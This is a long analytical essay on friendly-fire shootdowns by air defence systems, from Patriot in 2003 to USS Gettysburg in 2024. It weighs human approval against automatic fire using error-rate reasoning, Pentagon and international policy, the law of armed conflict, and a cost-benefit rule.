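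On Vincennes and Gettysburg, people could turn a track into a target themselves. Requiring a person's approval does nothing to prevent a mistake of this kind, because the person who made the mistake also approves the shot. People who argue for approval usually assume that the computer proposes targets and a person rejects the bad ones. An operator in that role can only reduce the number of mistaken shots, though he may also stop some correct ones.

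### Hessen and the Kuwaiti shootings

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which was also defending ships in the Red Sea, fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. Automatic fire would have depended on the same radar, so it would probably have missed as well. The same malfunction could also have let an enemy missile through.

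Because the Reaper had nobody on board, Hessen's crew had good reason to fire on weaker evidence than Gettysburg's crew needed. The case is a poor guide to whether Hessen's crew would have taken the same risk with a piloted aircraft.

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 was more serious, although all six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Later press reports suggested that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot them down, in which case no automated battery was involved. Neither government appears to have published an investigation that settles the matter.

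If the reports about the pilot are right, a person in a cockpit selected the targets and fired, so the choice between approval and automatic mode did not arise. If a ground battery was responsible instead, its operating mode is still not publicly known, so nobody can call the losses a failure of automation. The public also does not know what the person who fired could see or what orders he had, so nobody can call the losses a failure of human judgement either.

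### Why accident counts cannot settle the question

Comparing the number of these shootings with the number by Patriot doesn't show whether people are more or less dangerous than machines. That comparison requires error rates. The error rate for people is the number of mistaken shots divided by the number of decisions, and almost nobody outside the armed forces knows how many decisions air defence crews make.

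Gettysburg shows how much depends on the choice of denominator. That night the strike group also shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Air Force Times cited a chart in the investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy since October 2023. The same two mistaken shots give very different results:

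| Decisions counted | Total | Share that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Shots at supposed cruise missiles that night | 4 | 50% |
| Shots at all supposed threats that night | 6 | 33% |
| Shots across the campaign, if each of 200 attacks led to one correct shot | 202 | 1% |

These figures are rough, because some attacks involved several weapons and ships did not fire at every one. The count for that night also includes only reported hits, and it covers the whole group rather than Gettysburg alone. More importantly, the table leaves out every time a crew saw a friendly aircraft and correctly held fire. In a hypothetical example, if carriers recovered 50 jets a day for 100 days, that would add 5,000 decisions and reduce the error rate to about 0.04 per cent.

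Correct decisions to hold fire rarely become public. The third jet, on which Gettysburg held fire, became known only because the ship had fired at the other two. Alpha Battery reportedly saved an F/A-18 in 2003 by waiting, but that account comes from anonymous soldiers. Cases where an automatic system correctly holds fire are just as hard to count, since Phalanx may hold fire on passing jets thousands of times without anyone writing a report.

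Even with complete records, comparing error rates would be misleading because people and machines handle different cases. Commanders tend to use automatic fire against fast missiles and keep people in charge where friendly aircraft are flying. Suppose people and machines are equally good, each making one error in 100 hard cases and one in 10,000 easy ones. If people handle 1,000 of each, they make about ten errors in 2,000 decisions. If machines handle 100 hard cases and 9,900 easy ones, they make about two errors in 10,000 decisions. The human error rate is then about 25 times the machine rate, only because a larger share of the cases people handled were hard.

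Some accidents could also be classed as either human or automatic. On 2 April 2003 an officer ordered Patriot's launchers to ready and the system fired by itself. In 1996 a Japanese ship's Phalanx locked on to an American jet, and investigators blamed human error. It is unclear, too, how many errors to count when a single false belief leads to several shots, as it did on Gettysburg and may have done over Kuwait.

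The numbers of accidents are also small. If two accidents occur in a given period, the underlying average for such periods could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, using a standard 95 per cent interval. With a range that wide, either side could have a large advantage that the counts would not reveal.

A fairer comparison would test the automatic rules on the same tracks that the crews saw. The Navy could replay recorded radar and IFF data from the Red Sea through Aegis, using the automatic rules available to each ship, and compare the tracks Aegis would have fired on with what the crews did. The replay would have to include the faults that the crews faced, because working IFF would give the automatic rules an advantage that nobody on Gettysburg had. It would also have to include quiet days, when the right decision was not to fire on any returning jet.

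## What military policy and law require

No navy seems to have published such a replay, so officials have written rules for automatic fire without good evidence on whether people or machines make more mistakes. Their rules mostly cover which weapons a force may build and field. Commanders decide how a crew may use a weapon against a particular track. The law of armed conflict protects friendly aircrew much less than many people assume.

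### The American directive

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Patriot and Phalanx do this in automatic mode, and an Aegis ship does it while a doctrine statement that leads to firing is active.

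The directive mainly requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even senior officers have taken this to mean that a person must approve each shot. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle "to authorize the engagement". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, said he was "simply wrong". According to the online military affairs magazine War on the Rocks, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and the judgement that matters is the one people make when they authorise force before deploying the weapon. A commander who carefully decides to switch on an automatic gun for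 one night may therefore satisfy the directive, even if nobody assesses a target before the gun destroys it.

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before a service fields it. Systems that defend crewed ships and bases can skip this review. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the exemption covers operator-supervised systems that select and engage "materiel targets" (equipment, not people) to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The Department of Defense's 2012 text had a similar clause for local defence, but it covered crewed platforms only when the weapons defending them were on board. The 2023 version adds "networked" defence, which seems to let a weapon in one place protect a ship or vehicle in another.

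The exemption covers only the senior review. The services must still test these weapons, train their crews and reduce the chance of "unintended engagements", meaning force against anything the operators did not mean to target, such as a friendly jet. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, noted that the directive's list of possible causes of failure includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. All three contributed to the losses of 2003.

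Two of the exemption's conditions protect friendly aircrew less than they appear to. One limits targets to equipment, which stops a system from selecting people, but a crewed aircraft still counts as equipment. The other requires operator supervision, which the directive defines as operators being able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Phalanx can fire dozens of rounds before its operator reacts. That may be acceptable if the target is a decoy over open sea, but the first second of fire may be enough to bring down a friendly jet.

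The 2023 revision also exempted operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this made such weapons easier to develop. Of the exemptions, this is the most worrying for friendly aircraft. *M*, the number of lives lost to a missed missile, is zero when only an empty vehicle is at risk, so the firing threshold *F* / (*F* + *M*) is 100 per cent. By this calculation, a robot boat should never fire automatically at an object that might be a crewed friendly aircraft. The calculation changes if the boat is protecting a crewed ship behind it, but the exemption applies either way.

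### What it leaves open for one shot

The directive leaves most of what a Patriot or Phalanx crew would need to know to its commanders.

| Question | What the directive settles | What others must decide |
|---|---|---|
| May the system fire without approval? | It may, if it meets the policy's conditions | Which mode to use today |
| How long must an operator have to intervene? | No number of seconds | How much delay is acceptable |
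| Which tracks may it fire on? | Exempt defensive systems may select only equipment | Missiles, drones, aircraft or all three |
| Who must approve or supervise? | Trained operators, with no rank or post named | The person with engagement authority |

Had the directive existed in 2003, it would not have stopped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because a person chose that target and approved the shot, which is more human involvement than the directive requires. The arrangement that led to the loss of the F/A-18, however, falls well short of the directive, which requires an interface that gives operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Under that arrangement, carrying out the order "bring your launchers to ready" could also launch a missile. But commanders improvised it in the field, and a rule aimed mainly at designers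 may not affect what a unit does under pressure two weeks into a war.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is not much clearer than "positive human control", the older Pentagon phrase that Hawley complained nobody had clearly defined. The Pentagon has defended the vagueness by arguing, correctly, that the right level differs between weapons and situations. The same number of seconds would not suit both a sea-skimming missile and a slow drone. But the vagueness makes it hard for an inspector to tell when a unit has broken the rule.

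### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* warned that the update could radically change American policy. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a narrower update to the definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version is the latest public text and presumably still in force.

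The Pentagon does not announce every policy change. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In air defence, this would mean that a person could veto a shot but would not have to approve it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx has autonomously selected and struck targets in automatic mode for decades. The official probably did not count its software as AI, but if so, the assurance does not cover the weapons most likely to fire on a friendly aircraft.

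On 28 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on delays in getting counter-drone weapons to units. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This might have helped Tower 22, a base in Jordan, whose headquarters refused its request for a weapon that could destroy drones. The memo does not change the rules on when crews may fire.

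The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, touched on human approval but settled nothing for air defence. According to an Associated Press account in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon deemed lawful. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly described such weapons as ones that take people out of the loop entirely. He thought current AI models were too unreliable to run them, but did not reject them permanently. It isn't obvious whether his description would cover a Phalanx whose operator can veto a shot. The dispute was about AI models like Claude, and neither side proposed a rule for the fixed tests that existing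 guns and missile batteries use.

### Britain, the Red Cross and the campaigners

The British government opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence accepted that people can exercise control by setting a system's limits beforehand. It gave the example of defending a ship against hypersonic missiles, when a system may have to fire faster than a person could react. This is close to the American position, though the British put more weight on how people set up the weapon.

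The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," its official Cordula Droege told the Guardian, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Under the ICRC's 2021 position, a missile defence gun could stay lawful if its users limited its targets, where and for how long it operated, and the situations in which they switched it on. They would also have to supervise it and be able to turn it off in time.

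Only some of those limits would protect friendly aircrew. The ICRC would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, which would protect an airliner but not a friendly fighter. It would also keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present, but that would not protect a returning Tornado crew. Limits on area and time would help more, because a commander who has to specify when the gun is on can check that period against the flying programme.

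Human Rights Watch belongs to Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, and defines autonomous weapons broadly. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), its joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign, defines them as systems that select and engage targets by processing sensor data "rather than human input". An automatic Phalanx clearly fits that definition. But the three groups asked for a protocol "prohibiting certain autonomous weapons systems and regulating others", and a gun that fires at missiles would most likely be regulated rather than banned. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch treated such guns as automatic weapons and a step towards full autonomy, and doubted that a person with a few seconds to override one was much of a safeguard. The evidence from Patriot largely supports that doubt.

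The campaigners are more critical of the American directive. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the 2023 version with Human Rights Watch, thought it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them adequately. For defensive systems, however, both the campaigners and the Pentagon would allow a ship to shoot down a missile automatically, and they disagree mostly on whether the limits should be law.

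### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to work for two more years but no commitment to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

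States agreed that a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so a treaty is still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules, and listed air and missile defences among the systems that can be autonomous.

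All three rely heavily on missile defences, so they have a practical reason to be cautious about rules on automatic fire. But this is a poor reason to reject the proposals from the ICRC and the campaigners, because neither would forbid a Phalanx from firing at a missile. A treaty along those lines would also do little to protect friendly aircrew, because its supporters mainly want to protect civilians.

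### Friendly aircrew and the law of armed conflict

The same is true of the existing law. The law of armed conflict chiefly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, prisoners and aircrew parachuting from a stricken aircraft. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective and not civilian. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", so a battery's duty to its own side's pilots is at best indirect. (The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

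Antonio Cassese, the first president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, wrote in his textbook *International Criminal Law* (2008) that crimes by soldiers against their own forces are not war crimes. In 2009 judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone likewise held that the law of armed conflict does not protect fighters from violence by their own side.

Some authorities hold that parts of the law of war also protect a party's own forces. The ICRC argued in a 2016 commentary that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standard of humane treatment covers them. In 2017, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court ruled that Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese commander, could face war crimes charges over the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers in his own militia. Both concern deliberate abuse of people in someone's power, so they would hardly apply to a mistaken shot at a friendly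 jet returning from a mission.

One could also argue from the protocol's wording that a crew that skips a feasible check has failed in its duty to verify the target, whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and destroying an allied Tornado offers none. The protocol's definition of an attack seems a sufficient answer to this argument, but not a perfect one, since the Patriot crew believed it was firing at the adversary.

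In practice, the duty to protect civilians also helps friendly pilots. A crew that checks whether a track is climbing along an airway, as the crew of USS Vincennes should have done with Iran Air Flight 655, may discover that it is an allied jet. But checking a track against a list of airline flights will not identify a returning F/A-18.

National law does more, though mostly by holding people to account after an incident. Military courts can try people for dereliction of duty, but convictions are rare. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only one officer, a controller on an airborne warning plane, who was acquitted. People can also bring civil claims against the defence ministry. In 2013, in *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, the UK Supreme Court let negligence claims go to trial over a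 British tank that had fired on another in Iraq. The claimants blamed the ministry for failing to provide equipment and training to help crews recognise their own side. It is better to pursue the ministry over equipment and training than to blame a frightened gunner. But the ruling would have done little for the families of the Tornado's crew, because an American battery fired the missile and British courts generally cannot hear claims over what a foreign state's forces do in war.

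Rules of engagement are therefore a friendly pilot's main protection before a shot. Commanders can change them within hours, as the US Air Force did after the second loss of 2003, and can write them for a specific route, height or type of track. Commanders can also loosen the rules just as fast, usually in secret, and the pilots who depend on those rules may belong to another country's air force.

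## A test for when a person must authorise the shot

Commanders who write rules of engagement have to decide, for each kind of target, whether the system should wait for a person to authorise the shot. One way is to compare the friendly aircraft that waiting would save with the threats it would let through, as the rule below does. The rule is this reference's own reasoning and has no official standing.

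### The rule

Consider every track that the system labels as one kind of threat, such as a ballistic missile. Let

- *p* be the chance that a track with this label really is a threat,
- *c* the share of misclassified friends that an operator would reject, and
- *d* the share of real threats that get through because an operator approves too late or wrongly refuses.

*F* and *M* are again the losses from a mistaken shot and a missed threat.

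For each label, a requirement for approval saves (1 − *p*)*cF* on average and costs *pdM*. It is worth having when

(1 − *p*)*cF* > *pdM*,

which is the same as

*c* / *d* > [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*M* / *F*].

The earlier comparison of right and wrong rejections left out delay, which *d* includes. If an operator approves a shot two seconds too late, the system fails to intercept the missile, just as it would if the operator had rejected the shot.

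Both *c* and *d* measure what changes when approval replaces another arrangement. If the alternative is automatic mode, in which operators with a veto would stop 20 per cent of mistaken shots, and approval would stop 50 per cent, *c* is 0.3. Likewise, *d* includes only threats that the system would have hit if it had not waited for approval.

If a fratricide leads commanders to restrict a battery's fire, as the Air Force did in 2003, *F* includes the damage from any later missiles that the battery fails to stop, in addition to the lives lost.

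If approval never lets a threat through, *d* is zero, and approval is worth having even if it catches very few errors. If an operator catches no errors, as was probably close to true of the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado, approval can only do harm.

### Ballistic missiles

In 2003, Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles and one false one. The engagement against the false missile killed the pilot of the Navy F/A-18. Hawley includes both fratricides in a total of eleven "ballistic missile engagements", but the Tornado should be counted separately because the computer had labelled it as an anti-radiation missile.

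If nine are real and one is false, *p* is 0.9 and *p* / (1 − *p*) is 9. Approval is then worth having only if *c* / *d* exceeds 9 × *M* / *F*. The table shows the largest share of real missiles that approval could cause a crew to lose before it did more harm than good.

| Loss from a leak, compared with loss of a friend | Crew catches 25% of errors | Crew catches 50% | Crew catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
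| Equal | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 10 times greater | 0.28% | 0.56% | 1% |
| 100 times greater | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.1% |

If a crew catches half of the errors, requiring its approval is justified only if the delay lets through no more than about one real missile in 18, assuming a missile getting through is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If it is ten times as bad, the limit is about one in 180. The F/A-18 had one man aboard, and a ballistic missile that hits a crowded camp can kill dozens, so the lower rows are usually more realistic. On these figures, requiring approval for every shot at a ballistic missile is hard to justify unless the crew has enough time to make delay very rare.

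Nobody appears to have published measured values of *c* or *d* for air defence crews. Armed forces could measure them in simulators, but they would need many trials. Crews would have to face about 53 simulated missiles, without letting any through because of delay or refusal, to show with 95 per cent confidence that *d* is below 5.6 per cent. They would have to face about 540 to show that it is below 0.56 per cent. Measuring *c* to within ten percentage points would take about 100 misclassified friendly aircraft, mixed in with the missiles so that crews did not learn to expect them.

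The Red Sea campaign provides too little evidence to estimate *d* precisely. Even if destroyer captains approved every early shot at a Houthi ballistic missile, twelve approvals in a row without a loss would be consistent with a *d* of up to 22 per cent.

### How much weight the counts can bear

One error in ten engagements is very little evidence. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval for the share of false missiles would run from about 0.25 to 45 per cent. The figure of 9 in the calculation could then be anything from about 1.2 to nearly 400. If the crew catches half of the errors and the losses are equal, the largest acceptable *d* could be anywhere from 0.13 to 40 per cent.

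The counts also leave out tracks labelled "ballistic missile" that nobody fired on, and the rule needs the share of all such tracks that were real. If Riggs's anonymous soldiers were right, Alpha Battery declined to shoot at one friendly jet and Echo Battery at fifteen tracks that were probably friendly aircraft. Adding these gives nine real missiles and seventeen false ones, so the ratio of real to false falls from 9 to about 0.5. The rule would then allow a crew that catches half of the errors to let through up to 9 per cent of real missiles, even if a leak is ten times as bad as a fratricide. Without those sixteen tracks, the limit was 0.56 per cent.

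That is a very large change to base on one reporter's sources, and one fault may have produced all fifteen of Echo's tracks. But it shows that an army should log every false missile label, including those on which a battery held fire, because these logs will give commanders a much better estimate of *p* than a count of shootings can.

### Anti-radiation missiles

The Tornado is the only reported case from 2003 of Patriot firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile, and the alarm was false. One false alarm is too little evidence to estimate *p*, because it is compatible with any value up to 97.5 per cent on the same kind of interval. Taken literally, it would put *p* at zero, and approval would then be worth having however many threats it delayed.

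The computer's broad limits, the absence of Iraqi aircraft and the small number of people at risk near a radar are better reasons to require approval than the count. Suppose a third of such labels are correct, a hit on the radar would kill ten people and a mistaken shot would kill two. Then *c* / *d* has to exceed only 2.5, so a crew that catches half of the errors could fail to stop up to 20 per cent of real missiles before requiring approval did more harm than good.

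Against an enemy who uses many such missiles, the same calculation can give the opposite answer. If 95 per cent of the labels are correct, the limit on *d* drops to about 0.5 per cent. A setting that suited Iraq in 2003 could therefore be unsuitable in another war, or in the same war a month later.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so an approval step must also give the crew a real chance of catching the error. The Cove, an Australian Army website, examined the loss because Australia was about to adopt NASAMS, a missile system with similar automation. It notes that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew that knew the two jets were returning together would have had good reason to doubt that one of them was a missile.

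### Cruise missiles and drones

The rule also works when people supply the label, as they did aboard USS Gettysburg. The strike group shot down two real cruise missiles on the night the ship fired at two American jets, so *p* was one half. If a missile that got through would kill 37 people, as the missiles that hit USS Stark did, and a mistaken shot would kill two, *c* / *d* has to exceed 18.5. A second officer who had to agree to each shot, and who caught half of the errors, would be worth having only if he prevented less than 2.7 per cent of the group's successful shots at real missiles. That standard is demanding, but this value of *p* comes from one bad night, which is a poor sample of how often the watch was wrong.

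For small drones, the main reason to require approval is the chance that the track is really a helicopter or a light aircraft. Because *d* is low for slow tracks, even a small chance that people are aboard can justify checking with a camera.

### Choosing which shots need approval

A commander can require approval for some targets and not others. The simplest compromise is to require it by target class, as Patriot units did in 2003. Firing is then delayed only for the classes that need approval. However, the computer assigns the class and may get it wrong. Commanders could reduce this risk by also requiring approval based on measurements, for instance for any track below a certain speed, whatever its class. That would not help if the measured speed were false, as it might be with a ghost track.

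Orders that sound strict can have the same weakness. According to The Cove, the battery that shot down the Tornado was under "weapons tight", which allows a crew to engage only targets it has identified as hostile. Riggs had understood that Patriot battalions were under "weapons free", which is less strict. If The Cove is right, the stricter order made no difference, because the computer's label was enough to count as identifying the jet as hostile.

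Another option is to arm automatic mode only for a set time and sector. If a ship arms it for ten minutes in every hour and over 60 of the 360 degrees around it, only one friendly flight in 36 will encounter automatic mode, assuming flights are spread evenly across times and directions. However, a person must then approve any shot at a missile that comes from another direction or at another time. Somebody may also forget to disarm the system, so automatic mode should lapse unless the crew renews it.

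Friendly flights are seldom spread so evenly, and plans change. Commanders reassigned strike jets on the night of the Gettysburg shooting, so a sector based on the original flying programme might have been wrong by the time the jets came back.

Return corridors do the reverse by marking out airspace where the system should not fire without approval. McCarthy recommended combining them with "weapon control volumes" (blocks of airspace with their own firing rules) and wanted every system in the theatre to be able to display and apply both. The system would respond more slowly to a missile that flew down a corridor. A corridor also fails if the crew does not know about it. Air Force Times reported that, before the Gettysburg shooting, the carrier air wing's air defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the briefing.

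### Giving the crew better evidence

Requiring two independent sources of identification could raise *c* more than any change of mode could. This requirement can take two forms, which fail in opposite ways.

In the first form, a friendly report from any source blocks the shot. This rarely stops the system from firing at a real missile, unless an enemy imitates a friendly signal or the computer gives a missile the identity of a nearby jet. But the rule gives no protection if no source reports the aircraft as friendly. In the second form, the system may fire only if another source confirms the threat. This protects a jet whose IFF has failed, but it also blocks the shot at a missile that only one radar can see, such as a sea-skimmer that has just come over the horizon. That risk is probably too high for the last layer of a ship's defence.

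Both forms depend on the sources being independent. The crew that shot down the Tornado reportedly queried its IFF again before firing, but a second query to a transponder without power gives no new information. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, a second Patriot battery also identified the jet as a missile, so simply requiring two batteries to agree would have allowed the shot.

A second source gives less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If each of two sources fails to recognise a friendly aircraft one time in ten, and they fail independently, both will fail one time in a hundred. If a fifth of each source's failures come from a cause that affects both, both will fail about 2.6 times in a hundred.

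Unrelated faults can also coincide, as the IFF and radar problems did on the night Gettysburg fired. The Navy's investigators found that Link 16 had been degraded for weeks and that the strike group had left repeated IFF faults essentially unaddressed. Faults that last for weeks overlap far more often than faults repaired within the hour.

A commander therefore needs a rule for when a source of information is missing. The Cove recommends tighter rules of engagement for isolated batteries, and McCarthy wanted the Army to reconsider letting a battery work without outside information where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. This would make an isolated battery slower to defend itself, which would have been a reasonable trade-off in Iraq in 2003.

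### Moving the moment of decision

A crew can get more evidence by waiting until the last useful moment, the latest time at which an interceptor can still stop the threat. The Cove lists matching "the speed of engagement" to the threat among its lessons from the Tornado shootdown. Waiting usually gives up the chance of a second shot, and it can also mean intercepting a ballistic missile at a lower altitude. The Defense Science Board noted that in 2003 the coalition wanted to intercept at high altitude because it feared chemical warheads, and wanted each battery to defend a large area. A crew that waited would have given up some of that altitude and some of that area.

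Waiting also works badly when the last useful moment to fire comes at the same time for several threats, because the crew then has to make all its decisions at once. And the computer has to work out that moment from the track, which may be false.

How much waiting would have helped the Tornado depends partly on when the label appeared. The Cove says three minutes passed between the computer classifying the jet and the missile destroying it. That is hard to reconcile with the RAF Board's account, in which the start of the descent triggered the label and the missile struck soon afterwards. At 250 metres per second, a jet that loses 1.5 kilometres of height in three minutes is descending at about 2 degrees, whereas McCarthy describes a steep combat approach. If three minutes is right, the crew had more time to seek help, but a label that had lasted that long was less likely to change in a few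 more seconds.

A visible countdown can improve a veto. The display might show that the system will fire at a particular track in ten seconds unless somebody stops it. This would have addressed the misunderstanding in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, because the officer who ordered the launchers to ready would have seen that they were about to fire. The countdown takes ten seconds from the time budget, unless the system uses that time to prepare the shot anyway. The main weakness is that the system still fires if nobody responds, and several countdowns at once would make it harder to intervene in time.

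Aborting after launch avoids the delay, because the interceptor leaves at once and the crew keeps checking the target during the flight. If the target turns out to be friendly, only the interceptor is lost. But the crew has only the flight time to discover the error, and rounds from a gun cannot be aborted once fired. McCarthy lists the ability to terminate an engagement among the basic requirements for preventing friendly fire. It is a sensible last safeguard as long as nobody relies on it in place of checks before launch.

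Designers could reverse the default, so that the interceptor destroys itself unless a person confirms the target during its flight. As under approval, the target would not be hit if nobody responded, but the launch would not have to wait. This would suit long flights better than short ones. In a saturation attack, the crew could not confirm every target in time. Missiles would get through, as they would under ordinary approval, and the interceptors launched at them would be wasted.

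### The options against three losses

The table gives a judgement on whether each option would have prevented the 2003 losses of the Tornado and the F/A-18, and the shots Gettysburg fired in 2024.

| Option | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for this class of target | No: a person approved the shot | Possibly: someone would have had to judge the track | No: the captain approved the shots |
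| Wait until the last useful moment | Probably: the label was likely to change | Possibly: another battery had more time and held fire | Possibly for the first jet, probably for the second |
| Any friendly report blocks the shot | No: the battery had no outside source | Yes, if the warning plane's report had reached the right track | Possibly: friendly evidence existed but did not reach the captain |
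| A second source must confirm the threat | Probably | Only if the source was not another Patriot unit | Probably, if the source was not another person with the same belief |
| Automatic mode limited by time and sector | No: a person fired | Yes, if the limits excluded the jets' route | No: a person fired |
| Return corridor | Only if planners had allowed for the battery | Possibly | Only if the watch had known the plan |
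| Veto with a countdown | No: a person fired | Possibly: it would have revealed the coming launch | No: a person fired |
| Abort after launch | Unlikely: the crew had no new evidence | Unlikely: the pilot had less than ten seconds | Unlikely for the first jet, possible for the second |

Limits on automatic mode would have helped only with the F/A-18, because people fired the other shots. Waiting and independent evidence might have helped in all three cases. Even a short pause might have prevented Gettysburg's second shot, because someone on the radio was asking the ship to stop shooting at about the time it fired.

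The options look better here than they would in a real war because the table includes only mistaken shots. An option that blocked every shot would score perfectly. Three cases are also too few to rank the options, particularly when the people judging them know which aircraft were friendly.

### Can anyone price these losses?

Many people will object to dividing the deaths of soldiers by the death of a pilot. They may think that such losses cannot be compared, or that an officer is wrong even to make the calculation.

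But a commander who chooses a mode makes this comparison even if he never writes it down. Suppose that 90 per cent of labels are correct, that a crew would catch half of the errors, and that requiring the crew's approval would let through an extra 2 per cent of real missiles. On these figures, a commander who chooses automatic mode is acting as if a leak were at least 2.8 times as bad as a fratricide. He may be right, but the pilots who fly past his battery have an interest in knowing his view.

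He often does not need to know exactly how bad a leak is compared with a fratricide. If only a third of labels are correct and the other figures stay the same, requiring approval is better unless a leak is more than 50 times as bad. Two officers who disagree about whether the ratio is 1 or 20 can still agree to require approval.

A better form of the objection is that the rule is unfair, because it adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Automatic fire protects the people near the battery and puts the risk on aircrew, who may belong to another country and have no say in how it is set. In 2003 the risk was roughly one in 20,500 per sortie, so someone flying 30 sorties would have faced a risk of about one in 680. A coalition could set a ceiling on that risk and apply the rule only to arrangements that stay below it. This would sometimes let more people die in total, but soldiers are more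 likely to accept a danger that their commanders have limited and told them about.

Another objection is technical. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT whose accident theory McCarthy used, criticises risk calculations for treating the events that start an accident as independent. She argues that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, which a calculation based on fixed probabilities will miss. The Gettysburg case supports her view. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote afterwards that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, Air Force Times reported. A value of *c* measured with working IFF and a rested crew would have been badly wrong that night.

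This is a good reason to distrust any single calculation. Commanders should redo it when a data link fails, a new watch takes over or the flying programme changes. They should also keep some requirements whatever the result, such as a second way to identify aircraft. The rule still helps show which quantity matters most. On Gettysburg, for example, repairing the IFF would have done more to protect friendly pilots than asking the captain to be more careful.

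### Does approval have moral worth of its own?

Some people believe that a human should decide on every use of lethal force, even if people make more mistakes than machines. On this view, a pilot killed by an automatic system suffers a further wrong, because nobody considered whether he should die.

This argument is strongest when the intended target has people in it. A shot at an enemy aircraft may kill its crew even when everything works correctly, so there is a good moral case for having a person decide. A correct shot at a missile kills nobody. The wrong can arise only when an aircraft is mislabelled as a missile, and then the person who approves the shot believes he is destroying a missile, so he considers whether a pilot should die no more than an automated system would. Nobody decided to kill Kevin Main and David Williams when a person approved the shot at their Tornado, and it is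 hard to see how that approval showed them any respect.

The people the system protects have moral claims too. If a ship loses 37 sailors because an approval came three seconds late, their families could reasonably ask why the principle mattered more than the sailors' lives.

Someone who accepts this may still want to give approval some value of its own. The rule can include that value, *V*, as an extra benefit:

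(1 − *p*)*cF* + *V* > *pdM*.

A small *V* settles close cases in favour of approval, which is reasonable when nobody knows *c* or *d* very well. To require approval in every case, *V* would have to outweigh the expected loss of life even when a whole ship is at stake, which few people would accept if they were on board. It also seems wrong to count *V* when the operator approves every shot by reflex, since the supposed moral worth lies in a person's judgement and the operator isn't exercising any.

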